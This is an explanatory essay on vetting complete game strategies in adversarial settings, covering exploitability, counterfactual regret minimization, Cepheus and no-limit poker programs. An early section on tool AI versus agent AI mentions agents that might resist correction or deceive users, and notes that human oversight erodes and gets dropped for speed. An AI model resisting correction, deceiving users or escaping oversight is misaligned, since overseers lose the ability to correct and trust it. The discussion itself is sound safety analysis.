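# Screening complete contingent strategies instead of single proposals in adversarial tasks

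## What it means to screen a whole strategy

Generate-and-filter means producing many candidate solutions to a problem, testing them, and using one that passes. In drug discovery, for example, a program proposes thousands of molecules, a laboratory tests whether each one binds to a target protein, and chemists continue with the few that do. The protein does not adapt to the chemists' plans, so one test per molecule gives them most of the information they need at that stage.

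Screening single proposals works poorly in adversarial tasks with many moves, such as a negotiation or a game of poker, because a move's value depends on how the other side later replies. One fix is for the generator to produce complete contingent strategies instead of single moves. Such a strategy, which machine-learning papers call a policy, is a rule fixed in advance that gives an action for every situation the player could face. People vet these strategies before play begins.

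### Why use a filter instead of an agent

Part of the appeal of generate-and-filter is safety. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have long worried about agents that pursue a goal through one action after another. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal might resist correction or deceive its users. Under generate-and-filter, a person or a test checks each candidate before it is used, and nothing keeps pursuing a goal afterward.

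Holden Karnofsky put forward an early version of this idea in 2011 under the name "tool AI". Gwern Branwen quotes the argument at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool calculates which action would score best and displays the result, while an agent also executes the action. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and leaves the choice to the driver. Eric Drexler later applied similar thinking to large language models. In his proposed "open agency", generative models produce many plans, separate critics help select among them, and most plans go unused. *Role Architectures*, an essay on the same approach, assigns the final choice to humans.

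Branwen doubts that this arrangement is safe or stable. People who check outputs miss things, and they check less as their trust grows. They are also slow. If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the rest of the system can more than double its speed, and a firm that drops the overseer will beat one that keeps the overseer. Vetting a whole strategy in advance partly answers the complaint about speed, because the checking is over before play starts. But it does not prevent missed flaws, and probably makes them more likely, because a strategy contains far more to check than a single answer.

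In *Selection vs Control*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes selection from control. A selection process, such as testing molecules, can try a candidate, get feedback and discard it without affecting the quality of the next one. A controller, such as a missile's guidance system, follows only one path, and each choice changes which choices remain. Conducting a negotiation is also control. Screening complete strategies tries to apply selection methods to control problems. Engineers do this routinely, and Demski gives the example of training a robot's controller in a physics simulation.

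In some tasks with many steps, an agent can choose among attempts along the way. MIT News described a framework called EnCompass that clones an AI agent's running program to make several attempts in parallel, and backtracks when a language model makes a mistake. This works because a program can return to an earlier state, but a rival would still remember any offer it had already heard.

### A negotiation with three decisions

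In an invented negotiation over a used van, the seller could get $4,000 from a scrap dealer, and the buyer values the van at $10,000. The seller asks for $9,000 or $7,000, and the buyer either pays or counters with $5,000. If the buyer counters, the seller either accepts or sells to the scrap dealer. Both sides know all of these numbers.

The value of the proposal "ask for $9,000" depends on how the buyer replies. If the buyer pays, the seller gains $5,000 over the scrap price. If the buyer counters, the seller gains $1,000 or nothing, depending on the seller's own last decision. A filter could try to predict the buyer's reply, but a sensible buyer will base that reply on what the seller is likely to do with a counteroffer, which the proposal doesn't specify.

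A complete strategy fills the gap. Here are two of them.

| Situation | Firm strategy | Soft strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the negotiation | Ask for $9,000 | Ask for $9,000 |
| Seller asked for $9,000, buyer countered | Walk away | Accept $5,000 |
| Seller asked for $7,000, buyer countered | Walk away | Accept $5,000 |

Given the buyer's behaviour, either column produces a definite result. The standard definition of a strategy requires the bottom row even though a seller who follows either column never asks for $7,000. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines a strategy as an action for every history after which it is the player's turn, including histories that the player's own earlier choices rule out. Such entries can be read as instructions for what to do after a mistake. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*,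 offer another reading, in which the entries represent what other players believe the player would do. The first reading is the practical one for a strategy that a machine will carry out, since a bug or a garbled message can put the machine in a position its own rules should have excluded.

Osborne also notes that a player who tells an agent her strategy has given the agent enough information to play the whole game for her. Deploying a vetted program is this kind of arrangement.

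### Threats and weaknesses in unreached branches

The middle row of the table matters most for profit. If every buyer simply pays $9,000, both strategies earn $5,000 per van, and their sales records are identical however long anyone watches.

Now suppose a buyer learns the strategy beforehand. If the seller is firm, the buyer pays $9,000, because that still leaves a gain of $1,000 and a counteroffer would get nothing. If the seller is soft, the buyer exploits that weakness by countering and gets the van for $5,000, which cuts the seller's gain from $5,000 to $1,000. The firm seller's instruction to reject a counteroffer is a threat that keeps the price up even though it is never used.

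Carrying out the threat to walk away after a counteroffer costs the seller $1,000, so a seller who is free to reconsider will accept. Osborne analyses this problem with an entry game, in which a challenger may enter a market and the incumbent then fights or acquiesces. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters and the incumbent acquiesces, the challenger gets 2 and the incumbent gets 1. If the incumbent fights, both get 0. The incumbent would like to deter entry by threatening to fight, but once the challenger has entered, fighting gives the incumbent 0 instead of 1. The threat is therefore not credible unless the incumbent can commit to it in advance.

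So it matters whether a strategy is really fixed. For the van seller, a binding commitment that the buyer knows about is worth $4,000. But if the buyer does not know about the commitment or does not believe it, the buyer may counter, and the committed seller then walks away with no gain.

According to Osborne, a player with a fixed plan never gains by changing course midway if the plan is optimal at the start, given the other players' strategies, and those players stick to their strategies. This condition is hard to establish when screening a plan, because it depends on the behaviour of people who may be trying to defeat the plan.

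### Information sets, best responses and exploitability

Unlike the two sides in the van negotiation, card players do not see everything that has happened. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, illustrate this with a three-card form of poker. A player who holds the queen cannot tell whether the opponent holds the jack or the king. These are two positions in the game, but the player has to treat them alike. Together they form an information set, a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart.

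A strategy in such a game assigns a probability to every available action at each information set. It needs probabilities because a player who bets only with good cards soon reveals when they have them. It also has to be vetted as a whole because, with hidden information, the right action at one point can depend on parts of the game that play never reached. Checking every strategy individually is infeasible even in Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards and 288 information sets, which has more than 10<sup>86</sup> strategies that don't randomize.

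A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss, the opponent's best response is also the worst reply the strategy under test can face. The two differ in the van negotiation, which is not zero-sum. The buyer's best response to the firm seller is to pay, but the reply that hurts the seller most is to counter, which leaves both with nothing.

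For zero-sum games, Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, define exploitability as how much worse a strategy does against a best response than an optimal strategy would do. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{exp}(\sigma) = v^{*} - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

where σ is the strategy under test, τ ranges over every strategy available to the opponent, u(σ, τ) is the average payoff to the player using σ, and v* is the value of the game, meaning the average payoff that an optimal strategy guarantees.

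Rock-paper-scissors for a stake of $1 has a value of zero. A player who always chooses rock loses $1 a round to an opponent who always chooses paper, so the exploitability of that strategy is 1. If the player instead chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, that opponent wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. Choosing each option a third of the time reduces it to zero.

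One can measure exploitability without first solving the game to learn its value, v*, if one tests a strategy for each seat. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) adds up the shortfalls in the two seats. The value of the game to one player is the negative of its value to the other, so the two values cancel and only the best responders' winnings remain. Exploitability is usually given as half of that sum.

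The figure does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns.

### Three ways to check a strategy

The strictest check is to compute the best response, which covers every possible opponent, including those nobody has imagined. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes on ordinary hardware for five games with millions of information sets, among them a form of liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. But the computation has to account for the whole game tree, and many games of interest are far too large for that.

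The usual substitute is an opponent pool, a set of simulated opponents that the candidates play in test games. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers often evaluate strategies for large games against a fixed opponent that was absent from training. They do this themselves for no-limit Texas hold'em and the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu, where they report match results against existing programs. For mid-sized games, they report exact exploitability.

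Results from testing against a pool of opponents hold only for that pool. If some van buyers in the pool always pay the asking price and the rest always counter, the soft strategy beats the firm one because it gets $1,000 from every counteroffer. Against a buyer who has studied the seller's strategy, the firm one does $4,000 better. A designer would need to know which buyers to expect, but Rudolph and colleagues warn that the right distribution of opponents may be impossible to identify or may not exist.

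Timbers and colleagues give an example from Leduc hold'em of how far a match result can understate a strategy's weakness. An agent they trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, which adjusts behaviour by trial and error, lost an average of 0.72 per game to a near-optimal player. A best response to the agent would have won about 2.39 per game, slightly more than the 2.37 a best response would win against a player choosing actions at random.

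Adding a trained attacker to the pool can bring the screen closer to the best response. If the strategy under test is frozen, the opponent faces a single-player problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning can train it to solve. Against the Leduc agent, the attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained won about 93% of what an exact best response would win. However, a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and if it fails, it may only have needed more training.

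The remaining option is to read the strategy's code or prove something about it. A reviewer could find that the soft seller will take $5,000 without playing any games, because the instruction is in the code whether or not a buyer triggers it. Reading is of little use, however, when the strategy consists of millions of numbers in a neural network. A proof can cover all buyers at once, but only for the property that somebody thought to state. "The seller never takes less than $5,000 from the buyer" is true of both strategies in the table, so proving it would not help anyone choose between them.

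All of these checks require the designers to supply a source of candidate strategies, a model of the opponent, and a simulator, the program that stands in for the real rules or the real world during testing. A filter can choose only from the candidates it receives. If it takes the top scorer from a very large batch, that strategy may have won because of errors in the test. A quantilizer, an idea from alignment theory, instead samples at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution. The opponent model can be a pool of opponents or a worst-case assumption. Demski's remark that a search can do only as well as its model applies even to an exact best response. If a real buyer counters with $6,000, neither column of the table gives a response, because both strategies were complete only for the game their designers wrote down.

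It therefore makes sense to ask what any screen examined, how it did so, what it missed, and whether the strategy stayed fixed once play began. Many strong game-playing systems use decision-time search, which computes the next move from the position reached, and Drexler's open agencies revise their plans as results come in. This may well improve their performance, but a check on the original strategy does not automatically cover the moves they compute later.

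## Limit poker: a complete strategy that was checked exactly

The number of complete strategies grows exponentially with the number of information sets. If a player has k actions at each of n information sets, there are k<sup>n</sup> strategies that don't randomize, because any choice at one information set can be combined with any choices at the others. Kuhn poker, the three-card game from the earlier example, has 12 information sets, six for each player, with two actions at each. A program that plays both seats therefore has 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, such strategies. The same rule accounts for the very large count given earlier for Leduc hold'em.

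Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. Each of the two players gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear over the last three of the four betting rounds. The rules fix the size of the bets and the number of raises. Bowling and colleagues count 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> information sets in this game. Even if players had only two actions at each one, the number of strategies would have about 96 trillion digits.

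In 2015, researchers published a nearly optimal strategy for limit poker and measured its exploitability exactly. Both the computation and the measurement work with numbers attached to information sets instead of going through strategies one by one, so the effort grows with the size of the game.

### Weights on sequences

The oldest way to solve such a game starts with a table with a row for each of one player's non-randomizing strategies and a column for each of the other's. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a sum under linear constraints, then finds the best mixture of rows. The table is manageable for Kuhn poker, where each player has 64 such strategies, but it becomes too large to be practical in games with a few dozen decision points.

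The sequence form, which Romanovskii and later Koller and colleagues developed, assigns weights to sequences of a player's own actions instead. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and passes 60% of the time. If the opponent then bets, the player calls half the time and otherwise folds. The sequence "pass" gets a weight of 0.6, and "pass, then call" and "pass, then fold" get 0.3 each. The weights of the continuations must add up to the weight of the sequence they continue. Dividing 0.3 by 0.6 recovers the probability of calling. If the player never passes, all three weights are zero and the division fails, so the designer has to set the probabilities of calling and folding some other way.

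The average payoff is then

$$u(x,y)=\sum_{z} c(z)\,x(z)\,y(z)\,g(z)$$

where z ranges over the possible endings of the game, c(z) is the probability of the cards involved, x(z) and y(z) are the weights of the two players' sequences leading to that ending, and g(z) is the payoff. For a fixed opponent, this is a simple weighted sum of the player's own weights, which is what a linear program needs. The number of weights is about k times n instead of k to the power n. The first player in Kuhn poker needs 12 of them.

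Gilpin and Sandholm used linear programming in 2005 to solve a synthetic poker game with 3.94 million information sets. Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues describe a way to reduce the work by solving a restricted game with only some of the sequences, then using best responses to add more. But efficient linear programming needs memory proportional to the square of the number of information sets, and limit hold'em has too many.

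### Counterfactual regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which dates from 2007, needs memory only in proportion to the number of information sets. It plays the game against itself many times and adjusts both players' strategies after each iteration. For every action at every information set, it computes what that action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy if the player had deliberately played to reach that point. Subtracting the average for the player's current mix of actions gives the regret for the action. CFR adds up these regrets over the iterations and sets the next probabilities in proportion to the positive totals:

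$$\sigma^{t+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(R^{t}(I,a),0)}{\sum_{b}\max(R^{t}(I,b),0)}$$

Here R<sup>t</sup>(I,a) is the total regret for action a at information set I after t iterations.

For example, a Kuhn player who holds the queen and faces a bet loses 1 by folding. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. Suppose the player starts by calling half the time, and 40% of the opponent's bets are bluffs with the jack. Calling then averages −0.4 and the mix averages −0.7, so the regret is 0.3 for calling and −0.3 for folding. In the next iteration the player always calls. If the opponent has meanwhile stopped bluffing, calling loses 2 where folding would have lost 1. The totals are now 0.3 for calling and 0.7 for folding, and the player will fold 70% of the time. (The real calculation also weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's play are to lead to that point.)

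As Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) explain in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, a player's regret against the best non-randomizing strategy is no larger than the sum of the regrets at the information sets. The total regret at each information set grows at most with the square root of the number of iterations, so the average per iteration shrinks toward zero. Once neither player's average regret exceeds ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from their average strategy so far. CFR thus limits regret against every non-randomizing strategy while storing only a few numbers per information set.

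For limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues used a variant called CFR+, which updates the entire game in every iteration and resets negative totals to zero. The reset lets an action that did badly in the past return as soon as it becomes useful. In the example, folding would have started the second iteration with a total of 0 instead of −0.3, and the player would then have folded 77% of the time. Tammelin and colleagues proved that CFR+ has the same guaranteed rate of improvement as CFR. It is usually much faster, however. In a version of matching pennies, where two players each secretly choose heads or tails, CFR+ took 343 iterations to bring exploitability down to 0.001, compared with 3,539 for CFR.

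### Nine hundred core-years

Many hands in hold'em differ only in their suits, and merging the equivalent ones left 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup> information sets. The largest simplified version of the game previously solved had 3.8 × 10<sup>10</sup>. At four bytes per number, the regrets and the strategy would have filled 262 terabytes. The team rounded the numbers to integers and sorted the hands so that neighbouring values were similar and a program could predict each one from those before it. Storing only the prediction errors reduced the total to less than 11 terabytes.

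The team split the game into 110,565 parts after the second betting round and spread them over 199 computers, while another handled the first two rounds. Each of the 200 computers had 24 processor cores. An iteration took about an hour, and all 1,579 iterations took 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single core.

The run produced two candidate strategies, the average over all iterations and the latest one. The mathematical guarantee covers the average, which took another 6 terabytes to store, according to Bowling and colleagues. But in smaller games the latest strategy had often been better. The team measured the exploitability of both, found that the average was worse, and discarded it. The program Cepheus uses the latest strategy, which has an exploitability of 0.986 milliblinds per hand. A milliblind is a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each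 hand.

This choice between two strategies was the only step that looked like generate-and-filter. CFR+ produced both candidates by optimization, and sampling would have been hopeless. A player who ignores the cards and calls or raises with equal probability is exploitable for about 2,407 milliblinds per hand, more than three times as much as a player who folds every hand. A filter can still use the same check, which applies to any fixed strategy, however it was produced.

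### Computing the best response exactly

A best response is easier to find than an optimal strategy because the strategy under test is frozen. One pass through the game, from the endings back to the start, is enough. At each ending, the program multiplies the payoff by the probability that the cards and the frozen strategy lead there. Working backward, it adds up the values wherever the dealer or the frozen player acts. At each of the best responder's own information sets, it keeps the action with the highest value. The value at the start is the best response's average payoff.

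In limit hold'em, this pass would take about ten years at three billion positions a second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues reduced the time to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72 processors, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011).

Their program walks through a smaller tree containing only what a spectator would see: the bets and the shared cards. At each point it keeps a list of probabilities for the frozen player's possible private hands, of which there can be 1,326. It can use the same list for every hand the best responder might hold, which made the calculation an estimated 110 times faster. When a hand ends in a showdown, the program sorts the private hands by strength and evaluates them in one sweep, which was 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair. Merging equivalent suits made the tree 21.5 times smaller. The researchers then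 split the remaining work into 24,570 independent pieces that took about four and a half minutes each. The answer is still exact as long as the strategy under test treats equivalent suits alike.

Researchers used this method to measure programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, had beaten Hyperborean, a University of Alberta entry, by about 3 milliblinds per hand. But Rockhopper was exploitable for 300 milliblinds per hand, and Hyperborean for 135. Another program, PULPO, was exploitable for 399, yet it won the event scored by total winnings against the field. Exploitability measures only the worst case, so a designer who expects weak opponents may reasonably prefer a program like PULPO.

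The measurements also exposed a problem with how people built these programs. Competitors could not solve the full game, so they solved a simplified one that grouped similar hands. Johanson and colleagues followed two strategies while CFR kept improving them in the simplified game. Checking them only in that game would have shown steady progress, but in the full game their exploitability dropped quickly at first and then rose slowly.

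Once Cepheus existed, Bowling and colleagues could compare how much each older program lost to a best response with how much it lost to a nearly optimal player. The figures are in milliblinds per hand.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
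| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

In matches against Cepheus, the 2009 version of Hyperborean looked slightly better than the 2008 version, although it was far more exploitable. The designers of the 2009 version had solved the game in pieces, a method with no worst-case guarantee. The match results also don't show a clear difference between the last two programs, although one is almost three times as exploitable as the other.

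### A lifetime of test games

Since 0.986 milliblinds is not zero, Bowling and colleagues needed a standard for calling the game solved. They imagined a person who plays the best response to Cepheus without error, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That comes to 61,320,000 hands. Luck gives the result of a single hand a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, and averaging over N hands divides this by the square root of N. An average of this kind falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its true value one time in 20. The threshold is therefore

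$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105$$

big blinds per hand, or just over 1 milliblind. If a strategy's exploitability is lower than that, a lifetime of perfect play is too short to show with 95% confidence that the strategy is exploitable at all. Against Cepheus, the perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds over those 70 years, with a standard deviation of about 39,000, and would have roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind.

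Computers can play much faster than people, so the number of hands is not always the main obstacle, and the choice of opponent matters more. By the same standard, a best response would need only about 3,700 hands to show that Hyperborean 2010 is exploitable. Cepheus would need about 580,000 and would win only 8% of what the best response could. Computing the best response also gives its exact winnings, so a tester who has done that doesn't need to play the match.

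After the 2015 paper, visitors to a website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus. It won about 170 milliblinds per hand overall and 87 against the top fifth of those who had played at least 500 hands. These results are good evidence that Cepheus beats people, but weak evidence about the worst case. The exact worst-case figure covers every situation in the game, and the strategy needs no search during play. The figure therefore holds even against an opponent who has studied the whole strategy, which visitors could inspect on the website.

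### Checking what language models produce

Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since used exact exploitability to filter generated programs that compute strategies. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), they had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of CFR+. They ran each version on four small games, and versions that produced less exploitable strategies were more likely to be chosen for further changes. The winning program had lower exploitability than seven human-designed versions of CFR on 15 of 18 games and ranked in the top three on the rest.

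The check was exact for each game, but part of this success was specific to the four games used for selection. When the researchers removed a component that tracks how much the regrets fluctuate, exploitability typically rose about sevenfold on those four games but only about 7% on the other 14.

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) applied the exact check only after selection. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, they used language models to write programs that search for a move during play, and selected among the programs by their results in test games. One run evaluated about 6,400 candidates. Exploitability is a property of a fixed strategy, so they ran the search 20 times at each information set and recorded the average choices in a table. They then used the sequence form to compute exact best responses to that table.

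| Player | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em | Liar's dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| Standard search | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| New search rules | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| New search rules and evaluation of positions | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
| The same, with new guesses about hidden information | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| CFR after 100 iterations | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

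The new search rules clearly improved on standard search in both poker games, but the best search program for each game was still between 9 and 21 times as exploitable as the strategy that CFR found in 100 iterations. The programs were selected for beating the available opponents in test games, without regard to exploitability.

The programs guess an opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's actions, which may have made them easier to exploit. Li and colleagues argue that a worst-case opponent can take advantage of this by acting deceptively. The explanation is plausible, but the effect is small. Averaged over all the settings Li and colleagues tried, the guesses raised exploitability by about 0.06 in Leduc hold'em and 0.02 in liar's dice, and lowered it slightly in Kuhn poker.

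The exact calculation works only for games with up to about 100,000 information sets. The shortcuts for limit hold'em work for much larger games, but they depend on features of poker such as interchangeable suits and hands that a program can rank by strength. No-limit poker, in which players choose the size of their bets, is vastly larger than limit poker.

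## No-limit poker: strategies that won tournaments and were still badly exploitable

Players in no-limit hold'em can bet any number of their remaining chips, so a single decision can offer thousands of legal actions. The two-player game has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points when each player starts with 200 big blinds, as in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, compared with about 10<sup>14</sup> for the limit game that Cepheus solved. No computer could store a separate instruction for each decision point in the no-limit game, let alone compute an exact best response.

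Until about 2016, the strongest programs solved a much smaller version of the game and used that solution in the real one. Each program was still a complete strategy, fixed before play, and an annual competition tested them against one another. The top programs finished within a few hundredths of a big blind per hand of each other. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) showed that a simple opponent could win more than three big blinds per hand from programs of this kind.

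### Simplified cards, simplified bets and translation

The smaller game, which researchers call an abstraction, leaves out detail about the cards and the bets. To simplify the cards, designers sort hands into buckets with similar strength and similar chances of improving, and the strategy treats every hand in a bucket alike. Brown and Sandholm did this in a shortened game that ends after the second betting round. That round has 1,286,792 information sets for each sequence of bets, which they sorted into as few as 200 buckets, or about 6,400 per bucket on average.

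A program that uses buckets can't distinguish between hands in the same bucket. Two hands may be equally likely to win, for example, while only one contains a card that the opponent would need for a flush. That hand is the better one to bluff with, but if both are in the same bucket, the program has to bluff with them equally often.

To simplify the betting, designers allow only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. The resulting strategy has no instruction for any other bet, just as the van seller's table had no row for a counteroffer of $6,000. When an opponent makes such a bet, the program translates it into one of the allowed sizes.

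Suppose the pot is 1,000 chips, the opponent bets 750, and the program has a strategy only for bets of 500 and 1,000. If there is no further betting, a call makes money with any hand that wins more than 30% of the time. The threshold is 25% for a bet of 500 and 33% for a bet of 1,000. If the program rounds down, it calls with some hands that it should fold, and if it rounds up, it folds some hands that it should call with. It also starts the next round with the wrong pot size. Better forms of translation choose between the two neighbouring sizes at random, which makes the error harder to predict but does not remove it.

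These two steps reduced the game to roughly 10<sup>14</sup> situations (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017, *DeepStack*). Solving the smaller game still took a lot of computation. Baby Tartanian8, the program that won the 2016 competition, needed about 2 million core-hours and 18 terabytes of memory (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018, *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*). During play, it only looked up its moves in a table.

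### How local best response works

Lisý and Bowling's test, local best response, plays ordinary hands of poker against the strategy under test. Its one large advantage over a normal opponent is that it can look up what the strategy would do with any private hand.

At the start of a hand, the tester sees its own two cards and treats the 1,225 pairs that the opponent could hold as equally likely. After each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the strategy takes that action with that pair, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the strategy always raises with two aces but only one time in ten with a seven and a two, a raise increases the probability of the aces tenfold relative to that of the weaker hand.

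When it is the tester's turn, it assumes that nobody will bet again after its move. It estimates the value of raising by an amount a as

$$U(a)=fP+(1-f)\left[w(P+a)-(1-w)(c+a)\right]$$

where P is the pot, c is the amount needed to call, f is the probability that the opponent folds, and w is the probability of winning against the hands that don't fold. Folding is worth zero, and calling is worth wP − (1 − w)c, with w now taken over all the opponent's possible hands. The tester picks the action with the highest value.

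For example, suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and the tester would win 35% of the time if both players checked to the end. Checking is worth 3.5 big blinds. If the tester bets 10, the strategy folds half of its possible hands, and the tester wins 30% of the time against the other half. Betting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5 big blinds, so the tester bets.

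Like a trained attacker, local best response gives only a lower bound on exploitability, which can be far below the true value. Lisý and Bowling tested it against a player who always calls. The best reply is to wait for all the cards and go all-in with the better half of hands, which wins three quarters of those bets. With 200 big blinds at stake, that earns 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 per hand, because it went all-in as soon as it was a slight favourite. When restricted to checking or calling in the first two rounds, it won 49.

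### Small margins in the competition, large losses to the test

In the 2016 competition, Slumbot lost to Baby Tartanian8 by an average of 12 milliblinds per hand, and the third program, Act1, lost to the other two by an average of 17. Every match among the three had a margin below 24.

Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot, Act1 and two earlier competition programs from the University of Alberta. They also tested an experimental program that used exact cards but only pot-sized and all-in bets, and played with 100 big blinds instead of 200. Baby Tartanian8's team could not support a test in time. Lisý and Bowling expected that program to be highly exploitable as well, because its designers had removed some of its randomization to save disk space.

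The table shows how much local best response won, in milliblinds per hand. The margins of error range from 37 to 152.

| Actions available to the tester | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Exact cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets too, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
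| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 milliblinds per hand, the average of the small and big blinds. All four competition programs lost at least four times as much to the most successful version of the test.

Most of these losses came from the card buckets. When the tester used only bet sizes that the Hyperborean programs knew, so that they never had to translate a bet, it still won over 4,700 milliblinds per hand from each.

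The program with exact cards shows that simplified betting can also leave a program exploitable. When its opponent was limited to the bets in its simplified game, an exact best response would have won only 90 milliblinds per hand, and local best response lost 536. With 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2,403, and randomized translation reduced this only to about 1,981. A designer who had tested only the first set of bets might have concluded that the program was safe.

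The competition did not reveal these weaknesses because its entrants were too similar. The leading programs all used buckets, a few bet sizes and CFR, and none of them searched for the mistakes this method causes. More entrants of the same kind would have made the ranking more precise without exposing the problem. As in limit poker, the ranking was also a poor guide to safety, since Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more in the test.

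Even so, a real opponent might win far less than three big blinds per hand. Claudico, another program based on a simplified game, lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 91 milliblinds per hand, which Moravčík and colleagues describe as a huge margin by human standards. The professionals could not look up what Claudico would do with every hand. The test result is more relevant to a strategy that rivals can copy or query freely, and tournament results may be a better guide to one that stays secret.

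### Coin Toss: why a move has no value of its own

One remedy is to replace the table with decision-time search, which can use the real cards and the real bet. Chess programs have always worked this way, but Brown and Sandholm use a game called Coin Toss to show why such search can fail when information is hidden.

One player, the holder, sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails, then either sells it or plays. Selling earns the holder an average of $0.50 if the coin landed heads and loses an average of $0.50 if it landed tails. If the holder plays, a second player guesses the side. The holder loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. The guesser loses whatever the holder gains.

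If the guesser always chooses heads, the holder earns $0.50 by selling heads and $1 by playing tails, an average of $0.75. The table shows what the holder can earn against several guessing strategies.

| Guesser's strategy | Holder's best average |
|---|---|
| Always heads | $0.75 |
| Always tails | $0.25 |
| Heads 50%, tails 50% | $0.25 |
| Heads 25%, tails 75% | $0 |

The last strategy is optimal. Against it, the holder earns 0.75 − 0.25 = $0.50 by playing with heads and loses $0.50 by playing with tails, the same as selling in each case. The guesser cannot do any better, because the holder can always average zero by selling every coin.

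Now suppose the sale prices are reversed, so that tails sells for $0.50 and heads costs $0.50 to sell. The guesser should then choose heads 75% of the time and tails 25%. The guessing stage is the same, but the right strategy there changes because it depends on what the holder could have earned by selling, a branch the players did not enter.

A filter therefore cannot score the move "guess heads" by itself, because how often the holder plays with each side depends on how often the guesser makes each guess.

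### Unsafe and safe re-solving

A program can start from a blueprint, an approximate strategy for the whole game, and improve its moves during play. When play reaches a new part of the game, the program re-solves that part in more detail. The difficulty is making the new strategy fit the rest of the blueprint.

In Brown and Sandholm's example, the blueprint has the holder play 75% of the time with heads and 50% of the time with tails. The guesser calls heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits and pays the holder $1. The guesser's strategy is poor because forfeiting is never better than guessing. The holder's best reply is to sell heads and play tails, which earns $0.50 on average.

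Unsafe re-solving assumes that the holder has followed the blueprint so far. Under that assumption, a coin in play shows heads 60% of the time, so the guesser should always guess heads. But a holder who anticipates this will play only with tails and earn $0.75. The guesser is now more exploitable than before, even though it did the calculation correctly.

Safe re-solving gives the holder an imaginary option to leave before the guess and collect what playing would have earned against the blueprint, which is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. The guesser then needs a strategy that gives the holder no reason to refuse this payment. If the guesser never forfeits and chooses heads with probability q, playing earns the holder 1 − 2q dollars with heads and 2q − 1 dollars with tails. Neither amount exceeds the corresponding payment when q is between 50% and 75%, so the guesser can use any value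 in that range without becoming more exploitable than the blueprint.

The blueprint itself satisfies this condition, so the basic method may leave the guesser forfeiting a quarter of the time. A stricter method, Maxmargin, reduces the holder's earnings as far below both payments as possible. It sets q to 62.5% and lowers the holder's best average to $0.375.

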